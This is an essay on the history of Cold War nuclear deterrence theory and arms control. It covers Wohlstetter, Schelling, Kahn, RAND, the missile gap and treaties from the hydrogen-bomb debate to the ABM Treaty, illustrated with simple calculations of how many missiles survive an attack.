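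- **American bases with brief landings overseas to refuel.** This was the cheapest, and the result changed little when the Soviets had more bombs.

Refuelling on the ground did so well because a bomber would spend only two or three hours at a base near Soviet territory, on an irregular schedule, so an attacker would usually hit an empty runway. The other defences depended on how strong the enemy was, since the Soviets could respond to more bases with more bombs and to concrete with bigger ones. A bomber that was away from the base was safe however many bombs fell on it. Wohlstetter and his colleagues therefore also wanted radar warnings to trigger an evacuation of the American bases automatically, perhaps two or three times a year. They wanted this plan kept separate from the plan for attacking, so that saving the bombers did not require a decision to go to war.

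The solution worked only against bombers. Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that these defences would be useless against long-range missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning, and that the Soviets might have such missiles by the end of the decade.

### Why having bombs was not enough

The public heard about the problem in early 1959, when *Foreign Affairs* printed a short version of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958). In an essay that the bookseller AbeBooks reproduces, Brodie later recalled that Wohlstetter wrote the paper out of frustration with the Air Force.

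Deterrence requires the ability to strike back after an attack aimed at the weapons that are supposed to deter it. Most commentators then believed that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. Oppenheimer had compared them to two scorpions in a bottle. The journalist Richard Rovere thought that even if the Russians had 10,000 missiles and the Americans had ten obsolete bombers with a hydrogen bomb each, it would be madness for the Russians to attack. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He calculated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate places in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one surviving such an attack was about one in a million.

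He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences, and destroy its target despite shelters. The losses multiply, so if 80 per cent of the remaining force gets over each of the last five hurdles, only about a third completes the mission (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A weapon can also be excellent at one hurdle and poor at another. Missile submarines, for example, were hard to find but also hard to communicate with.

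Adding more bombers was, on its own, an expensive way to make up for their vulnerability on the ground. Wohlstetter put the five-year cost of a squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers at about half a billion dollars, while a Soviet missile that might destroy it on the ground cost perhaps $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

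He also pointed out that a government compares attacking with not attacking, which might look terrible too. Soviet leaders could be losing a war on their borders, facing revolts in Eastern Europe, or expecting an American attack. The inequality above leaves out what the attacker could lose by not attacking. If that loss looks disastrous, the same threat may no longer deter an attack. This seems to be the most durable part of the essay, because it doesn't depend on what weapons either country had in 1959.

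### How many missiles survive

Protecting missiles can make an attack much less attractive, even if neither side builds more of them. Suppose each side has 100 single-warhead missiles, and one side fires all of its missiles at the other's. If each has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, ten of the defender's missiles survive on average. If hardened silos reduce that chance to 30 per cent, the defender has an average of 70 left to retaliate with.

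Suppose every missile now carries three warheads, each accurate enough to have a 70 per cent chance of destroying a silo. The attacker can aim two warheads at each of the 100 silos by firing 67 missiles. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which happens 9 per cent of the time if the failures are independent (0.3²).

| Attack | Missiles the attacker fires | Defender's missiles left | Attacker's missiles left |
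|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead each, 0.9 chance | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| One warhead each, 0.3 chance | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Three warheads each, 0.7 chance | 67 | 9 | 33 |

With one warhead per missile, the attacker always uses more missiles than it destroys. In the first row, it destroys nearly all of the defender's missiles but uses all of its own. With three warheads per missile, it uses 67 missiles to destroy 91 and keeps 33, which it can use to threaten the defender's cities if the defender retaliates. The defender would gain just as much by firing first.

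Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. The hardened silos with single warheads come much closer to it than the other two cases. But the last row does not make an attack sensible, because the nine surviving missiles carry 27 warheads, enough to destroy 27 cities. The attacker would also need to trust weapons it had never used together, and to hope that the defender didn't launch its missiles before they were hit. The calculation shows how the pressure to shoot first can grow without either side building another missile.

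Having fewer missiles is not necessarily safer. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling considered a treaty limiting missiles on both sides, and supposed that the United States needed ten surviving missiles to retaliate adequately. If each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, an attacker can reduce 20 missiles to ten by firing 20, which an equal limit would allow it to have. To reduce 160 missiles to ten, it would have to fire four at each, or 640 in all. That is 480 more than an equal limit would allow, and it would have to hide them from inspectors. Brodie's view that numbers matter little is therefore true only of the missiles that survive an attack.

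### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Wohlstetter compared two vulnerable forces to gunmen in an old Western, where shooting first is the only good way to stay alive. Each gunman may want to go home, but he can't be sure that the other does. Even if he were sure, the other might be afraid of him.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied whether two rational sides' fears of attack could build on each other. An economist, he called this a multiplier effect. In a simplified example, suppose each side's chance of attacking in a crisis is 1 per cent for reasons of its own, plus half the chance it gives to the other side attacking. If *x* is each side's total chance of attacking, then *x* = 0.01 + 0.5*x*, so *x* is 2 per cent. If the fraction is nine-tenths instead of half, *x* is 10 per cent. If it is one, the equation has no solution and the fear grows without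 limit.

The fraction depends on how much a country loses by waiting. A government that could retaliate from submarines after losing every airfield can wait to see whether an alarm is false, but one that would lose everything has to decide in minutes. Better protection for one side's weapons can therefore make the other side safer too. Schelling wrote in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) that attention to surprise attack had widely changed thinking about arms control.

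### Threats that leave something to chance

Deterring an attack on your own country is easier than deterring one on an ally. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, but once the Soviets could destroy American cities, keeping that promise might lead to its own destruction. Schelling observed that a threat to retaliate is meant to prevent an attack, and that carrying it out after the attack hurts both sides. An opponent who thinks you will still be free to choose then will expect you to back down.

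His solution was to threaten a risk instead of a war. He compared it to two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. A government does the same when it sends troops into a local war or puts its forces on alert. It may want to avoid a general war, but the opponent knows that nobody fully controls what happens next.

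This also explains how a small Western army could help deter a Soviet invasion of Europe without being able to defeat it or guarantee that it would lead to nuclear war. The army could work like a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off a larger war as the invader advanced. Threatening a one-in-twenty risk of all-out war also leaves some room for mistakes. If the threat fails because the opponent misjudged it or couldn't stop its own troops, both sides still have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding such a war.

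But the risks accumulate. After 14 crises with a one-in-twenty chance of war each, a war is more likely than not (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). Schelling said that a government should generally keep the chance of accidental war to a minimum, but his theory implies that perfectly reliable controls would weaken the threat. Wohlstetter put more weight on reducing accidents. He praised the "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers that had taken off on a warning turned back unless they received a further order to attack, so that a broken radio could not start a war. A country can use such procedures to protect its bombers while it deliberately raises the risk of war in Europe, but if it made every part of a crisis safe, the crisis would no longer frighten anyone.

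### Kahn's case for surviving a war

Herman Kahn thought that a government should also prepare for deterrence to fail. He was a physicist by training who had spent eleven years working on weapons and strategy at RAND and had advised the Gaither Committee. In his shelter study, Kahn had argued that some nuclear wars would be far less terrible than others. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) extended that argument to all of military policy.

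Part of Kahn's case was prudence, since a war could start by accident. Wohlstetter agreed, and thought defences and counterattacks might raise the number of American survivors from 50 million to 120 million. Kahn also argued that the American promise to defend Germany was believable only if the United States could expect to survive a nuclear war and recover. If war was certain to destroy the country, no president would start one to save Germany, and the Soviets would know this. He therefore wanted shelters and air defences, as well as enough weapons aimed at Soviet bombers and missiles to make a first strike thinkable in an extreme case.

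Reviewers were repulsed by how cheerfully Kahn presented his casualty tables. The mathematician James Newman called the book "a moral tract on mass murder". That was unfair, because Kahn was trying to reduce the number of deaths and had to estimate them to do so.

The better objection comes from Schelling's argument about fear. Kahn's programme would protect America partly by destroying Soviet weapons before launch. Soviet leaders would see a rival that could hit their missiles and shelter from the rest, which would give them a strong reason to fire early in a crisis. The programme could make America's promises to its allies more credible but also make war more likely, and Kahn never found a convincing way to gain the credibility without the added risk of war.

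### RAND and its people

RAND began in 1946 as an Air Force project at the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948. According to RAND (1996), its founding terms gave it ready access to the Air Force at every level and as much freedom as possible to choose research goals. This freedom had limits, since the Air Force provided most of RAND's funding and the analysts depended on it for secret information.

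Schelling thought the theory of deterrence had developed slowly because the armed services, unlike medicine or economics, had no academic counterpart. The service academies mostly taught undergraduates, and the war colleges had no permanent research faculty. Officers learned to use force, but deterrence depended on threatening it, which he thought had more in common with bargaining. RAND hired mathematicians, engineers, physicists, economists such as Charles Hitch, and a few political scientists, including Brodie. Wohlstetter had trained in mathematical logic.

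Their characteristic method was systems analysis. An analyst chose a goal, worked out the full cost of several ways to achieve it, let an imaginary enemy respond as cleverly as possible, and looked for the choice that held up best when the assumptions changed. Wohlstetter's basing study is a good example. It relied much more on distances, prices and estimates of bomb damage than on game theory, which people often associate with the strategists. Schelling had hoped that game theorists would turn to practical conflicts, but in his preface to the 1980 edition he called that hope mistaken, because most of them had stayed with the mathematics.

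The strategists and the atomic scientists read and wrote for the same publications. Schelling complained that hardly anyone was building a general theory of deterrence, but he made an exception for a 1956 article by the physicist Chalmers Sherwin in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. An article on accidental war by Schelling (1960) first appeared in the same magazine. In it he complained that analysts had left the subject to novelists.

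They quarrelled over how much calculation the problem needed. Many physicists thought that a modest number of hydrogen bombs made further refinement pointless, and that the urgent task was to agree on limits. The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel prizewinner who had pioneered the mathematical study of military operations, asked how little the West needed to spend to keep global war abolished. Wohlstetter showed that Blackett had relied on a wrong guess. In 1956 Blackett had thought it unlikely that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile, but American weapon designers already knew how. Secrecy had caused his error. Analysts with security clearances could win such arguments using facts that their critics had no right to see, much as Groves had in 1945.

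The group moved into government when Kennedy took office. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) thanks more than 30 RAND colleagues for advice, including Hitch, Alain Enthoven and William Kaufmann. By the end of 1961, Hitch was in charge of the Pentagon's budget, Enthoven worked for him, Henry Rowen was a senior official in the Pentagon's office for international security, and Kaufmann was advising McNamara.

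### The missile gap that did not exist

By then their most alarming assumption, that the Soviet Union would have a large lead in missiles, had turned out to be wrong. After the Soviets launched the first satellite, American intelligence officials predicted that they could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, well before the United States did. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true figure was probably about four, and the United States had many more.

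Wohlstetter's argument did not depend on a count of missiles. He thought unprotected bombs might not deter an attack even if the two sides had equal numbers, and he criticised people who wanted to answer Soviet rockets by matching them. But he had also written that the United States might lack the power to deter an attack at critical moments in the 1960s. Such an attack required a large Soviet missile force, because a handful of launchers could not have destroyed the bomber bases. The balance was much less delicate than he feared, at least from the American side.

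The nuclear balance was delicate from the Soviet side. In 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach America, those missiles took hours to prepare, and its bombers stood on a small number of airfields. By Wohlstetter's own reasoning, the greatest danger was that Soviet leaders would expect an American first strike and feel they had to act before it came. The American strategists had written far more about the reverse case.

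They went wrong because the Soviet Union was secretive and they had decided to plan for what it could do rather than what it was likely to do. Wohlstetter and his colleagues had admitted in 1954 that they could not reliably predict Soviet capabilities two years ahead. Planning for the worst costs little if it leads to an evacuation drill or a stronger silo, but a thousand missiles are expensive and threaten the other side. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information the United States would have built a smaller arsenal. The later forecasts that Wohlstetter criticised underestimated Soviet forces instead.

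### Whether the strategists changed policy

In *Blind Oracles* (2006), the historian Bruce Kuklick argues that the strategists' analysis mostly justified decisions that officials had made for other reasons. If he is right, it matters less whether the strategists were correct, because governments would have done much the same without them.

The basing study is the hardest case for him. Bruce Smith, a political scientist who wrote a history of RAND in 1966, treated it as a clear example of outside research changing policy. The Air Force had planned to fight from overseas bases. After RAND's analysts briefed it, it brought most of its bombers home and used the overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

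The report itself is less clear. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote in 1954 that the Air Force was already moving towards the system they preferred, and they attributed the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile. The Air Force might have worked out for itself that Soviet bombs made airfields near the Soviet border dangerous. However, RAND had finished the first phase of the study in 1953 and briefed it widely before the full report came out, so those briefings may have prompted the changes. Vandenberg would also have had little reason to hurry the research if he had already decided. The study probably sped up the change and improved the details, particularly the idea of landing briefly to refuel. It is much less likely that the bombers would have stayed overseas for good without it.

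Other decisions fit Kuklick's claim better. Wohlstetter argued that the medium-range Thor and Jupiter missiles would be extremely vulnerable in Europe because they needed lengthy preparation and were within easy reach of Soviet weapons. The United States deployed them anyway to reassure its allies, a motive he understood and called urgent. The Navy, which had its own reasons for wanting a share of the nuclear mission, developed the missile submarine, the weapon that did the most to ensure that nuclear forces could survive an attack.

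People also read Wohlstetter's work selectively. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* accepts that a country can deter only with what it would have left after an attack, and concludes that America's forces must be "overwhelming". But Wohlstetter had warned against simply piling up weapons. Others thought he opposed overseas bases, so he explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* that he considered them indispensable.

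The strategists had more influence over how the Pentagon argued than over any single weapon. In 1962 Kaufmann helped McNamara announce that in a war the United States would try to attack military targets and spare cities. Within a few years McNamara stopped using this policy to decide how many weapons to buy, partly because the number of targets had no obvious limit. He settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, far fewer than the Air Force wanted, and defended the limit by calculating how many the country needed to destroy a set share of Soviet people and industry after absorbing an attack. Kuklick could fairly call that calculation a justification for a decision about money. But McNamara could not have resisted the generals without a way to say how many weapons were enough, and the idea of a protected second strike gave him one.

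### Rationality and morality

Deterrence theory assumes that opponents weigh possible gains against possible losses. Brodie and Schelling did not think everyone did. Brodie allowed that irresponsible or desperate men might again rule powerful states, and hoped that at least their generals would see the danger. Schelling defended the assumption of rationality because it made theory easier to build, and said the result might be either a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature. He noted that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. This limit is serious but not decisive, because even an unwise ruler can be deterred if he cares about something he would lose, and nearly all rulers do.

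A harder problem is making the threat of retaliation believable. Once the enemy's missiles have landed, retaliating will not bring anyone back, and it may provoke more attacks. A rational leader might therefore hold back, and a rational enemy might count on that. Governments can make retaliation more automatic, but this increases the damage from a false alarm. Kahn imagined an extreme version, a "Doomsday Machine" in which a computer wired to bombs would destroy all human life if the Soviets did something specifically prohibited. It would be cheap and perfectly credible, but almost nobody would want one. In practice, deterrence relies on the enemy's doubt that a shocked and angry government would act so rationally. That doubt has probably been enough to discourage a deliberate attack, but it does not protect against one launched by mistake.

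The moral objection to deterrence by punishment is that it threatens to kill millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Many philosophers and churches hold that if an act is wrong, sincerely intending to do it is wrong too, even if the intention makes the act unnecessary. Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that this principle fails when forming the intention is the only way to prevent a catastrophe. It may then be right to form the intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops accepted deterrence, but only as a temporary step towards disarmament.

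Kavka's argument is strong if the threat is necessary and very unlikely to fail, but weaker if a smaller force, or one aimed away from cities, would deter nearly as well. A government can't escape the problem by bluffing, with the president secretly resolved never to fire, because it still has to train thousands of officers to turn the keys when the order comes, and most of them have to intend to do it.

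## Arms control: limiting weapons without abolishing them

Schelling had shown that fear of attack can build on itself, so each side in the Cold War had some interest in keeping the other side's missiles safe. Around 1960, American strategists and scientists used this idea to develop a theory of cooperation between enemies, which they called arms control. They distinguished it from disarmament, which aims at fewer weapons and eventually none.

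According to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), the most widely used definition comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Schelling and Morton Halperin. They described arms control as an extension of military strategy. Enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of their arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. These aims don't necessarily require fewer weapons.

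Much of the thinking behind the book had appeared in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*. Its 21 contributors ranged from Kahn and Teller to the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued for unilateral disarmament. Donald Brennan, the guest editor, defined arms control as cooperation in decisions about building, deploying and using weapons. He allowed for increases in some weapons, and for tacit or even grudging cooperation. For example, he counted both sides' avoidance of poison gas in the Second World War as arms control. Brennan also thought that nearly every measure removes some dangers and adds others, so it should be judged by which are larger.

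In his own article for the issue, Schelling listed restraints the two powers already observed without a treaty. They didn't jam each other's military communications, and their bombers stayed behind lines the other side could recognise. He thought such restraint depended on self-interest and that pretending to trust each other would only get in the way. This was an unusual position in 1960. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that people who claimed common interests with the Soviet Union risked looking soft on Communism, and that most people thought of disarmament and military policy as opposites.

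### When more missiles are safer

Suppose each side has 30 missiles at ten unprotected bases, three to a base, and an attacking missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying everything at the base it is aimed at. If one side attacks first and fires two missiles at each base, each base has a 4 per cent chance (0.2²) of surviving. On average, the defender is left with about one missile, while the attacker still has ten.

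Now suppose each side replaces these with 200 missiles in separate concrete silos, and each attacking missile has a 30 per cent chance of destroying a silo. An attacker that fires all 200 has none left, while the defender still has about 140. An attack no longer disarms the enemy, although the situation would look nearly seven times worse to someone who only counted weapons.

The first of Schelling and Halperin's aims, avoiding an unwanted war, is therefore much better served. The other two are worse served, because silos cost money and an accidental war could now be much larger. If the harm grew in proportion to the number of missiles, the expected harm would fall only if the chance of war dropped below 15 per cent of its old value. The harm would probably grow more slowly than that, since the largest cities would be hit first, but the lower chance of war might still not make up for it.

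Protecting the original 30 missiles looks better, since about 21 would survive an attack by an equal force. However, as in Schelling's comparison of missile limits, the smaller the force, the fewer hidden missiles an enemy would need to overwhelm it. More weapons can therefore be safer when they are hard to destroy and cheating is hard to detect, though the advantage shrinks as inspection improves. Arms Control Wonk (2013) quotes a later critique in which the writer complains that nobody offers a convincing reason to prefer smaller numbers, except perhaps to save money. That goes too far, because smaller numbers could also limit the size of an accidental war.

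The United States made a similar exchange in the 1960s, when it retired its early missiles and built 1,000 Minutemen in silos and 656 missiles on submarines. It did this alone, and Soviet leaders could easily have seen it as preparation for a first strike. Schelling had foreseen this problem. He wrote that few weapons are clearly for striking first or for striking back, and that a satellite that seems to give friendly warning one year may look like a way to find targets the next.

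### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Fermi and Isidor Rabi had proposed a form of arms control eleven years earlier. After the Soviet test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "super". Eight of them met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October, and all advised against it.

The General Advisory Committee opposed the super, or hydrogen bomb, but not nuclear weapons in general. Its 1949 report recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and making atomic weapons available for the battlefield. The committee gave the super a better than even chance of working within five years, but objected to it because its power had no inherent limit. A bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing ones would destroy 20 to 100 times the area, which made it useful mainly against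 cities. The members thought the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate with.

The committee disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the super, which they hoped would limit war by example. Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States could probably detect another country's test from outside.

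This ingenious proposal relied on a technical finding in the main report that nobody could be confident in a design without testing it. A country that broke the pledge would therefore probably reveal itself before it had a weapon it could trust. The pledge also did not require foreigners to search the Soviet Union, a requirement that had contributed to the Baruch Plan's failure. Its weakness was that a country could secretly do everything short of a test and gain a lead of perhaps several years.

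Supporters of the super did not want to take that chance. Arms Control Wonk (2011) argues that Truman sided with Teller because he could not be sure that Stalin would show similar restraint. It quotes the Nobel-winning chemist Harold Urey, who was unhappy about the weapon but wrote, "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race." Secrecy also made the decision worse. According to The New York Review of Books, Kennan, who advised the Secretary of State on the subject, never knew how many atomic bombs his country had. He therefore could not judge whether they made the super unnecessary. On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead, without first trying the pledge.

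In hindsight, the risk of trying the pledge looks fairly small. The Soviet bomb of 1953, which drew partly on fusion, yielded 400 kilotons. Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog notes that this was less than the yield of an American bomb that used only fission, and the Soviets did not test a multi-megaton hydrogen bomb until November 1955. If the United States had waited for a Soviet test before building its own, it would have been behind for a few years but hardly defenceless. Stalin might well have broken the pledge or refused to sign it, but the Americans would have lost little by finding out.

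### The Oppenheimer hearing

In April 1954 the Commission opened a hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, and one of the charges concerned his advice on the hydrogen bomb. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said that his committee's opposition had not been unqualified or permanent. The Commission's lawyer reminded him that he had signed a statement that the super should never be produced, and Oppenheimer conceded that this meant opposing the whole programme. Teller testified that it would be wiser not to grant him clearance.

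Fermi and Rabi defended Oppenheimer. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) includes Rabi's testimony that Oppenheimer was a consultant, so a government that did not want his advice could stop asking for it. That would have been sensible, but the Atomic Energy Commission took away his clearance anyway. His old associations with Communists and his lies to security officers counted against him, as well as his advice. Even so, other advisers could see that officials might treat an unwelcome opinion as evidence of disloyalty.

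Scientists still had influence in Washington after the hearing. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee in the White House. One of its members, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, wrote the foreword to the Daedalus issue. He said that so little had been published on arms control because hardly anyone had worked on it, not because of secrecy.

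### The Manifesto, Pugwash and fallout

Six weeks before the hearing opened, the Castle Bravo test had shown how far fallout could spread. Bertrand Russell, who had once talked of preventive war, gave a BBC broadcast called "Man's Peril" in December 1954. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he wanted scientists to follow it with an authoritative statement on the effects of nuclear war. He and ten scientists, including Einstein and Joliot-Curie, signed one, and Russell released it on 9 July 1955.

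Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It said that no expert called this certain, but those who knew most were the gloomiest. The signatories' remedy was to abolish war. They thought a ban on hydrogen bombs would not last, because both sides would start making them as soon as a war began. They would still welcome a ban as a first step, since it might reduce the fear of surprise attack if each side believed the other had complied.

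Schelling also expected disarmed countries to rearm, but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that a small lead counts for more when both sides have few weapons, so an arms race that starts from a low level might be more violent. He therefore wanted both sides to keep enough well-protected weapons that a small lead would not matter. He admitted that this was "a poor second best" to a peaceful, disarmed world. His proposal required much less of governments than abolishing war would, which is its main attraction, but people would have to live with the danger indefinitely.

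The Manifesto called for a conference of scientists. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first one, which met in July 1957 in his birthplace, Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences became regular private meetings where Soviet and Western scientists could discuss weapons without negotiating for their governments.

Meanwhile, other scientists campaigned against nuclear tests because of the fallout. Strontium-90 in the fallout behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to milk to children's bones. Glaser (2025) notes in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that the Soviet weapon designer Andrei Sakharov warned in 1958 about another product, carbon-14, which stays in the environment for thousands of years. The American chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures against testing, and in 1962 he picketed the White House.

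Nuclear testing was far less dangerous than nuclear war, but it was already harming people, and a government could stop it at once. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing without a treaty. Schelling considered this real arms control because each side held back only as long as the other did, and he thought it might last. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, less than a year after his article appeared.

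### The measures of the 1960s

The Cuban crisis of 1962 made both governments more interested in agreements. One of Khrushchev's letters had taken about twelve hours to reach Washington and be ready for the president to read. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link. They chose written messages because these are easier to translate accurately and leave time to think. The hotline doesn't limit weapons, so the only thing to verify is that it works, which operators check by exchanging test messages. Schelling had proposed going further by stationing Soviet observers around the United States who could quickly reassure Moscow during a false alarm.

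The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Each side could check the ban from outside the other's territory, because aircraft can collect radioactive debris, underwater microphones can pick up explosions at sea, and satellites can detect the flash of a test. An underground test is harder to identify because it can look like a small earthquake. In the late 1950s scientists had also found that a tester could muffle the explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviets would accept at most three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban.

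The campaign against fallout seems to have mattered, because Kennedy mentioned children with leukaemia when he defended the treaty on television. But the treaty did more for public health than for arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and nearly all the later tests were underground.

During the same period, the United States began putting electronic locks on its warheads, starting with those in Europe. Nobody could arm a locked weapon without a code from higher authority, which made it much harder for a rogue officer, an ally or a thief to use one. The Soviets could not verify that the locks existed, but they had good reason to want them to work. American officials described the idea publicly in late 1962, hoping the Soviets would copy it. This was arms control in Brennan's broad sense, and it did not require either side to give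 up weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to keep more countries from getting the bomb. It recognises the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. They promised not to help others get one and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to build bombs, and in return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. To check that they keep this promise, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material, compare the results with the operators' records, and install seals and cameras.

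Lilienthal's consultants thought this kind of inspection of national plants was hopeless in 1946, but it has worked better than they expected. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine do today. Alliances and the cost of a bomb programme probably explain part of this. Inspection has also failed, most seriously in Iraq, which was able to hide a bomb programme until 1991 because inspectors mostly visited the sites it had declared. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

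The nuclear powers have done much less to keep their side of the bargain. Mian, a Princeton physicist, writes that the other members were already unhappy about this in 1995, when the nuclear powers pressed them to extend the treaty indefinitely. In 2017, 122 countries agreed on a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

### The agreements of 1972

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against long-range missiles. Each could keep two small sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each. At the same time as the treaty, they signed a five-year freeze on long-range missile launchers, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

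The reference article *Arms Control* describes the two sides' long-running disagreement over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Satellites let the negotiators avoid this problem because each side could photograph the other's silos and large radars without entering the country. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. They also set up a commission to discuss complaints.

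Satellite monitoring worked reasonably well in the best-known case of cheating. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one in the interior could help to guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar deep inside Siberia, long before it could have been part of a national defence. Detection did not bring prompt compliance, however. The Soviet government denied for years that the radar broke the treaty, then admitted in 1989 that it did and agreed to take it down.

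Relying on satellites also affected what the negotiators could limit, because satellite images showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I did not limit warheads, and the United States, which was ahead in putting several on each missile, did not want to give up that lead. Multiple-warhead missiles threatened strategic stability more than any other development, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

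### Why they gave up most of their shielding

Neither government had a large missile defence to give up in 1972. The United States had no working system, and the Soviet one around Moscow was small. The dispute over Safeguard had shown how cheaply an attacker could defeat a larger system, so an agreement could spare both sides the expense of building one.

A missile defence too weak to stop a full attack can also be dangerous, because it might still stop retaliation after a first strike. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its enemy's defence can stop 60 of them. If the country attacks first, about 940 get through. But if the enemy strikes first and destroys 95 per cent of the warheads, only 50 are left, and the defence might stop them all. Each side therefore had reason to fear even a modest defence on the other side, especially as missiles became more accurate.

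Brennan rejected this reasoning and, according to Arms Control Wonk, parted from his colleagues over it. He popularised the mocking acronym MAD for "mutual assured destruction". He had a good point about accidents, since a small defence could stop a few missiles launched by mistake and save millions of people. The treaty allowed such a defence only around the permitted sites. It did not restrict shelters, so both governments could still protect people from fallout.

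### Whether experts carried the ideas to governments

The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in a 1992 article, *The Emergence of Cooperation*, that a network of American experts developed the theory of arms control, won over their own government and then spread the theory to the Soviets. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista made a similar argument about contacts between American and Soviet scientists.

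Soviet opinion on missile defence did change as they describe. At the 1964 Pugwash conference, two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, and most of the Soviet participants disagreed. In London in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still maintained that a defence that prevents an attack does not cause an arms race, and he angrily rejected McNamara's argument when they met that June. A year later the Soviet government agreed to discuss limits on defences, and in 1972 it signed the treaty. Soviet and American scientists discussed the subject throughout this period, at Pugwash and in a smaller study group organised by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty.

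But the Soviet government also had other reasons to change its mind:

- **Cost.** The Moscow system was expensive and could not cope with missiles that carried many warheads and decoys. This explains why the Soviets might stop building defences, but they could have done that without a treaty.
- **Parity.** By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in land-based long-range missiles. It could now accept a freeze without accepting inferiority, which accounts well for SALT I but less well for a limit on defences.
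- **Competitive advantage.** The Americans had better radars and computers, and in August 1969 the Senate let Safeguard go ahead. A treaty was the surest way to stop a race in defences that the Soviet Union might lose.

The last of these is the strongest rival explanation. Soviet generals could work out without American scientists that an American shield would weaken Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union also later built very large missiles with many accurate warheads, which is hard to explain if its leaders had adopted the whole theory of stability.

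The experts still seem to have had some effect. They had worked out a bargain over defences before either government wanted one, and had explained it to Soviet scientists who could repeat the argument in Moscow. Self-interest probably explains why Soviet leaders changed their minds when they did, but the experts' work helps explain why a treaty on defences was available by then. Adler's claim is stronger for the United States, where members of the network held office, including Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser.

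Jervis is more sceptical about the experts. He attributes the success of arms control under Mikhail Gorbachev in the late 1980s mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union. He is probably right about the deep cuts of that period, but the two governments had agreed to limit weapons in 1972 without such changes. Scientists also helped Gorbachev. Glaser describes American seismologists in July 1986 with portable instruments in Kazakhstan, where a private group had arranged to monitor the Soviet test site. Moscow had resisted inspectors on its soil for decades, and the scientists' presence showed that it could now accept them.

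### What is left of the agreements

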